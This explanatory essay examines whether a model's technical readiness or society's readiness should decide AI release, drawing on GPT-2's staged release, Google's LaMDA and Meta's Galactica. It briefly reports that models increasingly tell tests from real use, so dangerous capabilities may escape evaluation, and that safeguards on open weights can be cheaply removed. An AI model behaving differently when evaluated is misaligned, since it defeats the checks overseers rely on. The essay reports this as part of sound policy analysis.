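# Whether the readiness of AI technology or of society should decide when powerful language models are released

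## What readiness means in a release decision

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use a trained AI model and when. The developer can release the model to everyone, give it to selected organisations, wait, or keep it inside the company. Since 2019, developers who held language models back have given two different reasons. Sometimes the model was faulty because it made things up or outsiders could easily bypass its safeguards. At other times the developer was fairly satisfied with the model but worried that people might trust it too much or that criminals might use it to attack unpatched software. Engineers can use a delay to fix a faulty model, but if people are unprepared, the work falls to teachers, court officials and system administrators. A developer that confuses the two problems can wait for months and gain very little.

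A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a person types in. With further training, it can answer questions, write computer code or operate other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. The model first learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The developer then refines it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and builds a product around it with a chat window, web access and filters. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the product built around it. The difference matters because a developer can release the same model with strong or weak safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse. One such filter is the misuse classifier, a separate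 program that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs.

### The release options

The most closed option is internal deployment, in which the developer uses an unreleased model for its own work. Under limited access, the developer lets only chosen organisations or testers use the model. Under general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use it. Even then, the model usually stays on the developer's computers, and customers reach it through a website or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists enforcing rules of use, monitoring, and revoking access as powers the developer keeps under it.

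A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up the power to recall it, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run their own copy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams who hold the parameters can cheaply remove some safeguards. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranges the release options on six levels from fully closed to fully open. More closed releases make risks easier to control but concentrate power in a few companies.

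A developer can also move from one option to the next. In a staged release, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019, the developer starts with a smaller version of the model or a smaller group of users and expands in steps, taking time between them to assess the effects.

### Whose readiness

Technical readiness is how reliably a model, with its safeguards, does what its developer intends in realistic use and under attack. Laboratory scores are weak evidence of it. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often overstate a system's usefulness because the tests leave out the complexity of real tasks. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.

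Societal readiness is how well users, institutions and infrastructure can use a model without harm and withstand its misuse by others. Users need to know when to doubt an answer and how to check it. Institutions such as courts and hospitals need procedures that settle who checks the answers and who is responsible for mistakes. People who never use the model need defences against those who misuse it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails, each tailored to one employee of a company. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, restrict who may open sensitive files, and plant false documents to make stolen ones less useful. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for such measures, which require no change to the model, and sort them by whether they avoid the harmful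 use, defend against it, or remedy its results.

The developer also has to be ready, with the people and tools to test the model, run it securely and notice when something goes wrong. A company can have a decent model and well-prepared customers but nobody whose job is to watch for warning signs. Internal deployment is the first test of this readiness, since the developer is then the only user.

### Less benefit, or more danger

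"People are not ready for this model" can mean that they will get little out of it, or that somebody will get hurt. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public education system that became technically viable and then stalled over issues such as approvals, data-sharing rules and referral pathways. Their benefits came late or not at all. By contrast, when a criminal uses a model to write emails to a company, the company faces a real loss and may get no benefit from the model.

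Saying that society is not ready for a model can mean that people would benefit little from it or that it would harm them. Comparing how a person would fare with and without the model can separate the two claims. A tenant who cannot get a sensible answer about her lease from a chatbot is roughly where she was before, but if she withholds rent because of a wrong answer, she is worse off. Only the risk of harm is a reason to hold a model back. If the problem is low benefit, people need to be taught to use the model, and they may learn faster if they have access to it.

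A model's danger is also not enough to decide whether to delay its release, because a delay reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time well. Bengio and colleagues looked at measures meant to make societies more resilient to AI and found little research on whether they work. Funding is also small. They count up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute for safeguarding societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

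### Two formal scales

Engineers have rated the readiness of technology for decades. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked in a mission. The scale had seven levels at first and grew to nine in a 1995 white paper, according to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people and machines work together, published a companion scale in *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021). The American National Standards Institute approved the standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, in September 2021. Steelman and Handley give the final wording of the scale's nine levels in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*. The table applies both scales to an invented chatbot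 that answers tenants' questions about their leases.

| Level | What the developer must show on NASA's scale | What the developer must show on the human readiness scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The idea is sound, and a limited version answers some lease questions correctly | The developer knows who the tenants are, what they tend to misread, and what the answers must do for them |
| 4–6 | The parts work together in the laboratory, then on full-scale, realistic leases | Tenants cope with parts of the task on a prototype, then with the mature design in a realistic setting |
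| 7 | A prototype with all key functions runs in the housing office's real systems | Representative tenants use it successfully there |
| 8 | The finished product, with bugs removed and manuals written, passes its tests | Tenants' use of the finished product passes its tests in real operations |
| 9 | The product has worked in real service | It has worked across the full range of tasks and conditions, and the developer keeps monitoring how people perform with it |

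HFES (2023) released wording for public comment that would let a developer test early versions on students or its own designers, but would require testers who resemble the real users from level 5 onward. A chatbot tested only by its makers would fail at level 5, even if its answers were good.

The name "human readiness" is misleading, because HFES define it as the readiness of a technology for its intended users and exclude the users' own physical or mental readiness from the standard. The US Army's Stinger missile shows why one might exclude it. Soldiers had to go through 18 steps to fire the missile, and its kill probability turned out 30% lower with real operators because the designers had assumed perfect human performance. On the human readiness scale, the problem was an unready missile rather than undertrained soldiers, and the solution is a simpler missile. Similarly, when users misread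 a chatbot, some of what looks like a lack of skill is poor design. Neither scale covers the victims of the fraudulent emails, because they are not users.

In an early-2021 draft of the standard, HFES also rate the risk of a gap between the two readiness levels. From technical level 6 onwards, they rate it as high if human readiness lags by one level and very high if it lags by two. Early in development, it is often safe for human readiness to be a level or two ahead. The US military adopted the standard in August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), a programme should likewise advance on both scales together. The risk ratings are a committee's judgement, and the draft defends them mainly by the cost of late design changes. That argument is weaker for a hosted chatbot, because its developer can alter it overnight.

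Both scales also fit a general chatbot badly because they assume the system has a known job. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the human scale to AI by adding a technical and a social test at every level. Its worked example is a program that helps maintenance staff decide which repairs come first, and that program has one workplace and a few kinds of user. By contrast, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports a comment about general models from a 2020 workshop on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. One participant said that a model that accepts any input has behaviours that nobody can fully anticipate.

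A readiness rating has to apply to a particular use. *Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education* (2023) rated 118 studies of language models in teaching this way, and put 89 of them at level 2, only seven at level 5 and none at level 6. Those figures are old, but the method still makes sense, because the same model could rate 9 for drafting emails and 2 for marking essays. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020) gives another useful rule, that a system is only as ready as its least ready component. An excellent model behind an untested misuse classifier therefore gets the classifier's rating.

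### A worked example of expected harm

For accidents, a simple product shows how the two kinds of readiness combine:

Expected harm per use = chance the model errs × chance nobody catches the error × loss from an uncaught error

In an example with invented numbers, a model errs in 2% of uses and people miss half of the errors, so 1% of uses go wrong. The developer can delay release by three months and use the time in one of two ways. Engineers could halve the errors, which would reduce the share of uses that go wrong to 0.5% (1% × 50%). Or trainers could teach users to check answers, which would cut the share of missed errors from 50% to 45%. Then 0.9% of uses would go wrong (2% × 45%), so the engineering work would prevent five times as many failures as the training.

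Suppose instead that the engineers have already fixed what they know how to fix, and three more months would only cut errors from 2% to 1.8%. Users, meanwhile, have had no instruction, and a simple rule, such as checking each answer against the lease, would halve the share of errors they miss. Engineering would then reduce uncaught errors to 0.9% of answers, and training would reduce them to 0.5%. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, halving either one halves the harm. The developer therefore has to work out which factor it could shrink by the larger fraction in three months, and it can't do that from general facts about models or people.

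The calculation has several weaknesses. First, its factors are not independent, because people check less when a tool is nearly always right. If engineers halve the errors but users then miss 80% of those that remain, 0.8% of uses still go wrong and most of the gain is lost. Yalim and Handley point to this kind of overreliance in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Waiting also forgoes benefits. Suppose each use is worth $2 and each uncaught error costs $100. If the model is released today, it does an average of $1 of harm per use, leaving a net gain of $1. After the successful engineering, the net gain is $1.50. A three-month delay gives up $1 per use during those months and gains an extra 50 cents per use afterwards, so with steady use it pays for itself six months after release. The weak training programme adds only 10 cents per use, so it would take thirty months to make up for the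 delay, and by then a newer model may well have replaced this one. Both figures assume that the work has to happen before release, which is often not the case. They also assume that later gains can make up for earlier losses, which is false if the loss is a catastrophe.

While one developer delays, rivals may release similar models. Tamkin and colleagues report that participants in the GPT-3 workshop guessed a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results. The cost of matching a model also falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Once that time has run out, further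 delay by one developer protects almost nobody.

Harm from deliberate misuse has to be estimated differently, because the model may do exactly what the criminal wants. The harm depends on how many people attempt misuse, how often the safeguards fail, how often the victims' defences fail, and how much is lost when both fail. Training users reduces none of these unless the training also reaches potential victims.

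### The Collingridge dilemma

To use either sum, a developer would need to know the numbers before release, and often it cannot. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980, in a statement that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects show only once people have used a technology on a large scale and adjusted their lives to it, and that by then some of them have an interest in keeping it as it is.

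The dilemma explains much of the disagreement over readiness. Engineers can find many of a model's faults before the public uses it, so a developer with a faulty model has a clear reason to wait. The choice is harder when people are unprepared, because that can be a reason either to release the model or to hold it back. If its effects are impossible to foresee, people can prepare only by encountering the model, and the developer should practise iterative deployment, releasing successive models early so that it and society learn from real use. If the effects are hard to reverse, the developer should hold the model until schools, courts and software makers have caught up. Bengio and colleagues argue that governments face the same problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

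Collingridge's proposals for keeping technology controllable, as Genus and Stirling describe them, include keeping several options open, choosing technologies that still perform well when people make mistakes, and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. By that last standard, limited access is a better first step than open weights, because a developer can withdraw access but can't recall weights once they are published. General release of a hosted model falls somewhere in between. The developer can switch the model off at any time, but doing so becomes harder once customers rely on it.

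## GPT-2 in 2019: a model held back to give society time

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but did not release the full model. AI researchers at the time usually released a new model online with the paper describing it, so that others could check and build on the work. OpenAI published the paper, a much smaller version of the model and some code for generating text, but withheld the training data and training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing emails.

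OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. When given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz who had found them. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI held the model back because it thought society was unready, not because of these faults. A forger could throw away the bad attempts and wouldn't mind if the story was false. The company was worried about readers, and wrote that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online.

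*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis drawing on 42 interviews, traces how OpenAI's staff reached the decision. In 2018, colleagues urged a senior member of staff not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. That winter, while in an airport, he generated fake stories about Theresa May and Brexit and was alarmed by how good they were. The staff also had less immediate motives. They expected Google to announce something similar and wanted to announce theirs first, and they wanted AI researchers to get used to holding models back before stronger models made it necessary.

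### How staged release worked

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its policy again in six months. It first called the plan a staged release in May, when it published the second of four model sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. OpenAI later relabelled the three smaller models, so each appears with two parameter counts. The last column of the table shows how credible people found each model's text, on average, in a Cornell University survey.

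| Release date in 2019 | Parameters | First label | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

At each stage, OpenAI published one size of GPT-2 and watched what people did with it. Before deciding whether to publish the next size, it also gave selected outside groups access to larger, unpublished sizes, under a contract that barred them from sharing the model or using it for anything beyond the agreed purpose. OpenAI listed the factors it had considered in May, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish an equivalent, any evidence of misuse, and the demand for beneficial uses. It released the 355-million-parameter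 model partly because it believed many others could already train something similar.

By August OpenAI had four partners. Cornell studied how readily people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether its text was still detectable after someone had trained it further on specialised material.

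In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. It did not say how bad either would have to be, so the same finding could support opposite decisions. If readers turned out to be easily fooled, OpenAI could wait, or it could publish the model so that more people could work on defences. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that in April a colleague had "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how little research they had to base such decisions on.

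### What OpenAI found

In the first published results, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell reported that 72% of people in one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples from the model's output, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model.

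By November, Cornell had scores for the different model sizes, shown in the table. The largest model scored only 0.19 points above the one already public, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release it. That reasoning is fair for the final step, since a forger would gain little by switching models. But the previous step, from 355 million to 774 million parameters, raised the score by 0.65 points. A developer that compares each model only with the last one it published can arrive at a dangerous model through a series of small increases. The scores also measure only whether people believed the text, not whether it changed anyone's opinions or whether propagandists had been short of text.

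Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its own detector, a language model trained to distinguish GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages, caught about 95% of the largest model's output. In August the company had estimated that a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The gap matters because people write most text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector is right about 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote more than four in five of the flagged posts. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and flag only 990 human ones. OpenAI concluded that a detector would have to be combined with human judgement, public education and data about where a text came from. It published its detector anyway, though it knew that forgers could use it to practise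 evading detection.

The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for all four ideologies. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but OpenAI found very little evidence that anyone was misusing it. It came across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

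This was weak evidence of safety. OpenAI could not see how people used the copies they downloaded, and it had just found that machine-written text was hard to recognise. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Its largest model was also not yet public, and the 774-million-parameter model had been out for only eleven weeks.

### The case for independent research

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after OpenAI announced its decision, made a case for releasing the model, although its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse what they release.

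Many researchers objected that OpenAI had shut out the people best able to study the model. Rowan Zellers led a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that had asked for access. He told Shevlane that OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the parameters and with a fixed method of choosing words. His team wanted to study text that would be harder to detect, which the demonstration didn't allow. Between April and late May they built their own model, Grover, which wrote fake news on demand. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. An adapted version of Grover could detect such articles, and Zellers took this as proof that researchers need access to dangerous models to find defences against them.

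Some of Shevlane's other interviewees disagreed. One researcher said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced good defences against nuclear weapons. A member of OpenAI's policy team said that AI researchers could help with detection, but that they had no idea how someone might use a model to help topple a government. The company was consulting experts on disinformation about that question.

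The objection is still a good one against the way OpenAI shared the model. OpenAI gave access to only four partner groups, though a developer can include many more researchers without publishing the model. The large sets of sample texts it released in May helped people working on detection, but samples are no substitute for a model that researchers can alter and test. Shevlane also found that the restrictions partly undermined their own purpose, because some of the researchers OpenAI turned away then built copies.

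### The charge of publicity

Other critics thought OpenAI was advertising. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8. The test measures how well a model predicts the words of Wikipedia articles. Lower scores are better, and GPT-2 had scored 17.48 against the previous record of 18.3. Some researchers also resented that journalists had tried the model before they had.

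GPT-2's methods were not new, as the joke implied, but the test did not measure the ability that worried OpenAI, which was writing a coherent page. Shevlane agrees that this ability was new. He adds that a laboratory can hardly warn people about a powerful new capability without also seeming to claim credit for it. The staff he interviewed admitted that the decision was partly symbolic, so they did want attention, at least for the idea of holding models back. That gave outsiders a reason to discount the warning, though it doesn't make the staff's fears insincere.

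### Copies of the model

The most damaging objection to the plan was that others could make their own GPT-2. OpenAI had conceded from the start that some researchers could do this, and hoped only to limit their number and gain time. A professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the result unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used around $43,000 worth of computing time donated by Google. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and described how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher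 thought that releasing GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that laboratories would one day need time to make far more dangerous systems safe, and that mocking or undercutting a cautious developer now would make that time harder to get. This persuaded Leahy to keep his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, so his restraint mattered mainly as an example to others.

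Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. On most tests of word prediction, the copy scored between OpenAI's two largest models. They too had used free computing from Google, worth $500,000, but most of it went on ten training runs, the first of which turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make such a copy for under $10,000. He said Google gave the computing away to show off its own chips, which were then the easiest way to train such a model. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model whose style and subject were easier to control.

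The delay still had some effect despite replication. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and until the Brown students none had published a copy of the largest version. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing its models, waited for OpenAI. So did the Israeli company AI21, which thought the fears overblown but deferred to colleagues who had thought hard about them. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that the adaptation buffer, the time it kept a comparable model from malicious users, lasted about four to seven months. The buffer had run out by late August or September, but OpenAI held on to its largest model until November. Larger models were public by then, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case.

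### What came of the nine months

OpenAI's failure to find misuse could mean that the model was never very dangerous and the delay was needless, or that the delay and the warnings kept it from criminals until people were better prepared. The Brown copy gives some support to the first explanation. For about eleven weeks before the final release, anyone could download this model, which was nearly as good as the one OpenAI was holding back, and the company still found no sign of abuse. But criminals might have needed longer to adopt the model, and OpenAI could easily have missed any abuse.

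The second story is true only if somebody also used the time to become harder to fool. In August, OpenAI published a timeline of events since the announcement. It lists research papers, demonstrations, a program that completes code, a dinner about publication norms and testimony to the US Congress about synthetic media. No entry describes a social network installing a detector, a newspaper changing how it checks stories, or anyone teaching the public to be more sceptical. Zellers acknowledged to Shevlane that detectors help only if platforms adopt them and readers care whether news is real.

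Holding GPT-2 back probably gave society little direct protection. OpenAI learned much about its model, including that detection alone would not be enough, but it could not make schools or websites act on this. Most of those who changed their behaviour were other AI developers. In early 2020, Google withheld the parameters of a new chatbot, and Microsoft withheld those of a language model with 17 billion parameters, eleven times as many as GPT-2. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft did so because of concerns about text generation. Fear of bad press also played a part in such decisions. The episode was a success only as a rehearsal for later releases, which was one of the staff's aims from the beginning, but this did not require keeping so many researchers away from the model.

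OpenAI later treated release as a way of preparing society. Meanwhile, language models have become far more capable than GPT-2, which could continue a text, though often only after several attempts, and did poorly on highly technical subjects. It scored 71% on a test of common-sense reading, a record at the time, when people scored above 92%. Later models can write whole programs, and in 2026 Anthropic withheld one, Claude Mythos Preview, so that others could first repair vulnerable software. In November 2019, OpenAI had predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent. The lack of recorded misuse of GPT-2 is therefore little reassurance about later models, because some of the faults that limited its usefulness also made it harder to misuse.

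## LaMDA and Galactica: models judged too unreliable for the public

OpenAI held GPT-2 back because people might use it to write fake text that readers would believe. Google and Meta soon had a more basic problem, as their language models gave users false answers. Google showed its model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from general release. Meta put its model, Galactica, online in November 2022 and withdrew the public demo on its third day.

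### Google's reasons for keeping LaMDA back

Google built LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) to hold open-ended conversations. When the company presented it, Eli Collins, a vice-president, acknowledged that such models could pick up biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told The Verge that Google spoke of vetting LaMDA's training text but did not explain how.

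At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported the answers given by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI. According to The Verge (2022), Google's executives thought chatbots were too immature to release to users because they were biased, used toxic language and tended to make things up. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* adds that Pichai and Dean denied that Google lacked the ability to compete, and said it had to protect its reputation for accuracy. These accounts of the meeting are second-hand, but they fit what Google was saying in public. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) reports that James Manyika, another senior executive, had spoken earlier that month of an "extraordinary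 range of risks and challenges".

A company's reputation is a good guide to harm only when users notice the mistakes. If a chatbot gives a plausible false answer, the company's reputation may not suffer even though the user acts on the error. Still, Google had reason to be stricter than a start-up. People use its search engine to check things they have heard elsewhere, so they would probably catch fewer errors there than in an unfamiliar chatbot, and the same model could do more harm under Google's name.

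Waiting did not stop Google's models from making things up, a problem known as hallucination. In February 2023, while ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing were gaining ground, Google demonstrated its chatbot Bard in what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demo. In April Pichai said that nobody in the field had yet solved hallucination and that all models had the problem (Fortune, 2023). Competition is therefore a better explanation for Google's faster pace than any improvement in accuracy.

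### Blake Lemoine's claim

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that LaMDA could think and feel like a child of seven to nine. Google put him on leave after he spoke out and fired him in July for violating its security policies. Fortune (2022) reported that Pichai dismissed the claim in September and cited the failings of Google's own voice assistant as evidence that AI was not sentient.

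LaMDA's statements about its feelings were poor evidence that it had any. The model had learned from text by people, who often describe their hopes and fears, so it would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine believed the statements even though he worked at Google, which built the model.

Lemoine did raise an open question, since there is no agreed test for whether a machine can feel. Pichai's answer doesn't provide one, because a clumsy system could still be sentient. But Lemoine also answered the question himself, even likening LaMDA to a child of a particular age, and the lack of a test doesn't support his answer.

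Google's secrecy also made such claims hard to check. In *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman complains that an unnamed Google engineer promoted LaMDA with edited dialogues but would not share the full transcripts or even put outsiders' questions to the model.

Google's leaders described LaMDA's problem as false answers, which engineers might eventually reduce. Lemoine's mistake suggests a second problem, that people will take a chatbot for a person. If an insider could do so, many members of the public would too. Better engineering could make this problem worse, because a more fluent and accurate chatbot would seem more human.

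### Galactica's three days online

Meta announced Galactica on Tuesday 15 November 2022 as a remedy for the flood of scientific papers. It had trained the model on 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with proteins, chemical compounds and encyclopedias. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), the paper Meta published with the model, claimed that the model could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". The researchers asked it for 434 well-known equations by name. It got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, but still got nearly a third wrong.

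Visitors to the website could type in a request and receive a literature review, lecture notes or an encyclopedia article. Some asked for absurd things, and one received an article about an imaginary research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). The demo returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", as Vice reported, probably because automatic filters blocked these legitimate subjects even though they allowed dangerous nonsense like the crushed glass article.

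Researchers who asked Galactica about their own fields were more worried by its plausible errors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, found that 85% of an article it wrote about him was false. Two academics writing in The Conversation found that it used the right vocabulary for their subjects but confused the details of related algorithms. They argued that the tool is useless for explaining things if only an expert can check its explanations.

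Meta took the Galactica demo down on Thursday 17 November but left the models available for researchers to download. Removing the demo protected casual visitors from being misled, but it did little to stop anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers.

### How a model invents a reference

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about making realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video. The model gave him a paper and a code repository by Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. The paper was fictitious, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. Black predicted that real researchers would collect citations for papers they had not written, and that other authors would then copy those citations.

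Galactica could make this mistake because it wrote references in the same way as any other text. Meta's researchers had put special markers around each citation in the training data, with the title and the first author's surname between them. To get a citation, a user or program supplied the opening marker, and the model predicted what came next, one fragment at a time, without looking up the paper. After a passage about avatars, a title about clothing and 3D shape was likely, and so was the name of someone who worked on them. If many papers cited the same article, its title appeared often in the training data, and the model would probably reproduce it. For an obscure article, it might pair a plausible title with a plausible but wrong author.

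Taylor and colleagues had measured how often the model named the right paper. They compared its results with those of a keyword search and a more advanced search program they had trained for the task.

| What the model had to cite | Galactica, largest size | Keyword search | Trained search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of a machine-learning concept (644 cases) | 51.9% | 30.9% | 27.6% |
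| The source of a concept from another field (110 cases) | 69.1% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| The paper cited at a given point in an unfamiliar article (1,869 cases) | 36.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

Galactica easily beat both search programs, and Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that language models could replace search. But the scores count all wrong answers the same. A search program that fails returns a real paper, which the reader can open and reject, whereas Galactica could return one that did not exist. Many of Galactica's wrong answers may still have been real papers, so its score of 36.6% does not mean that it invented the other 63.4%.

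Cleaner training data did not solve the problem. On an 817-question test of truthfulness, the largest Galactica scored 26%, against 21% for Meta's earlier general model, OPT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation. If a model cannot tell false statements from true ones, ordinary training will lead it to produce some false ones. A model can learn the rules of grammar from millions of examples, but it cannot use a general rule to work out who wrote a little-known paper.

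### Misuse or misplaced trust

The critics concluded that Meta should not have offered Galactica as a source of knowledge. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users. He tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and added, "Happy?" In a comment under Gelman's article, he described Galactica as a predictive keyboard for scientists and compared its critics to people who would ban kitchen knives because of stabbings. He said that many of the critics had never tried it, and that the team had taken the demo down because the critics' hostility upset them. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, later told VentureBeat (2023) that the reason was to make sure the demo did not mislead people into using it.

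LeCun had a point about the crushed glass, since anyone who asks for an article in praise of eating it knows what they are doing and could write the same nonsense without a model. But Black asked an ordinary research question and still received a fictitious paper. On the day of release, LeCun had announced that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". When he objected to people's quick trials, the computer scientist Ernest Davis said, in a reply quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, that the makers of a home page should not invite visitors to submit titles for wiki articles if they don't want submissions.

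LeCun and his critics nearly agreed on one safe use. The academics in The Conversation thought Galactica might at best serve as a fancy autocomplete for people already competent in their subject, which is close to what LeCun meant by a predictive keyboard. An expert who accepts or rejects each suggestion will catch many of the errors, but the website offered finished articles to anyone, including people without the expertise to check them.

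The developers also knew about the fault. Taylor and colleagues wrote that models needed a way to verify their output before anyone used them in production, and every result in the demo carried a warning that it might be unreliable. Earlier that year, Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, whose job was to consider potential harms to society. An article in The Conversation suggests that this team might have prevented the blunder, though nobody can know.

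### Why ChatGPT stayed up

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. ChatGPT also made things up in confident prose, yet within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. She was defending her own company's work, and the article gives no figures to support her, but there is no evidence that Galactica was withdrawn because it was much less truthful than ChatGPT.

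OpenAI and Meta set different expectations for their models. OpenAI admitted in its announcement that ChatGPT could write plausible but false answers and that this was hard to fix. Meta also published warnings, but it offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge and named it after Isaac Asimov's fictional encyclopedia of everything. Meta's Pineau said that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big.

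The interface probably widened this gap. ChatGPT answers in a conversation, where a user can question a doubtful statement. Galactica's website produced encyclopedia articles and literature reviews, which readers normally assume somebody has checked. A person could also copy such an article elsewhere without the warning.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human ratings of its answers and taught it to decline some requests. Meta had included examples of tasks in Galactica's training data but had not then tuned the model to follow instructions, a step that Taylor and colleagues recommended as future work. Training to refuse might have prevented the crushed-glass article and some of the worst headlines, but it would not have helped Black, because the model had no reason to refuse his question.

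The audience also mattered. Meta presented Galactica to scientists, who cared about references and tested it on subjects they knew. Many of ChatGPT's users wanted a poem, a draft email or some code, where a false fact either did no damage or went unnoticed. That would make ChatGPT more popular but no safer, since errors can do harm even when users don't notice them.

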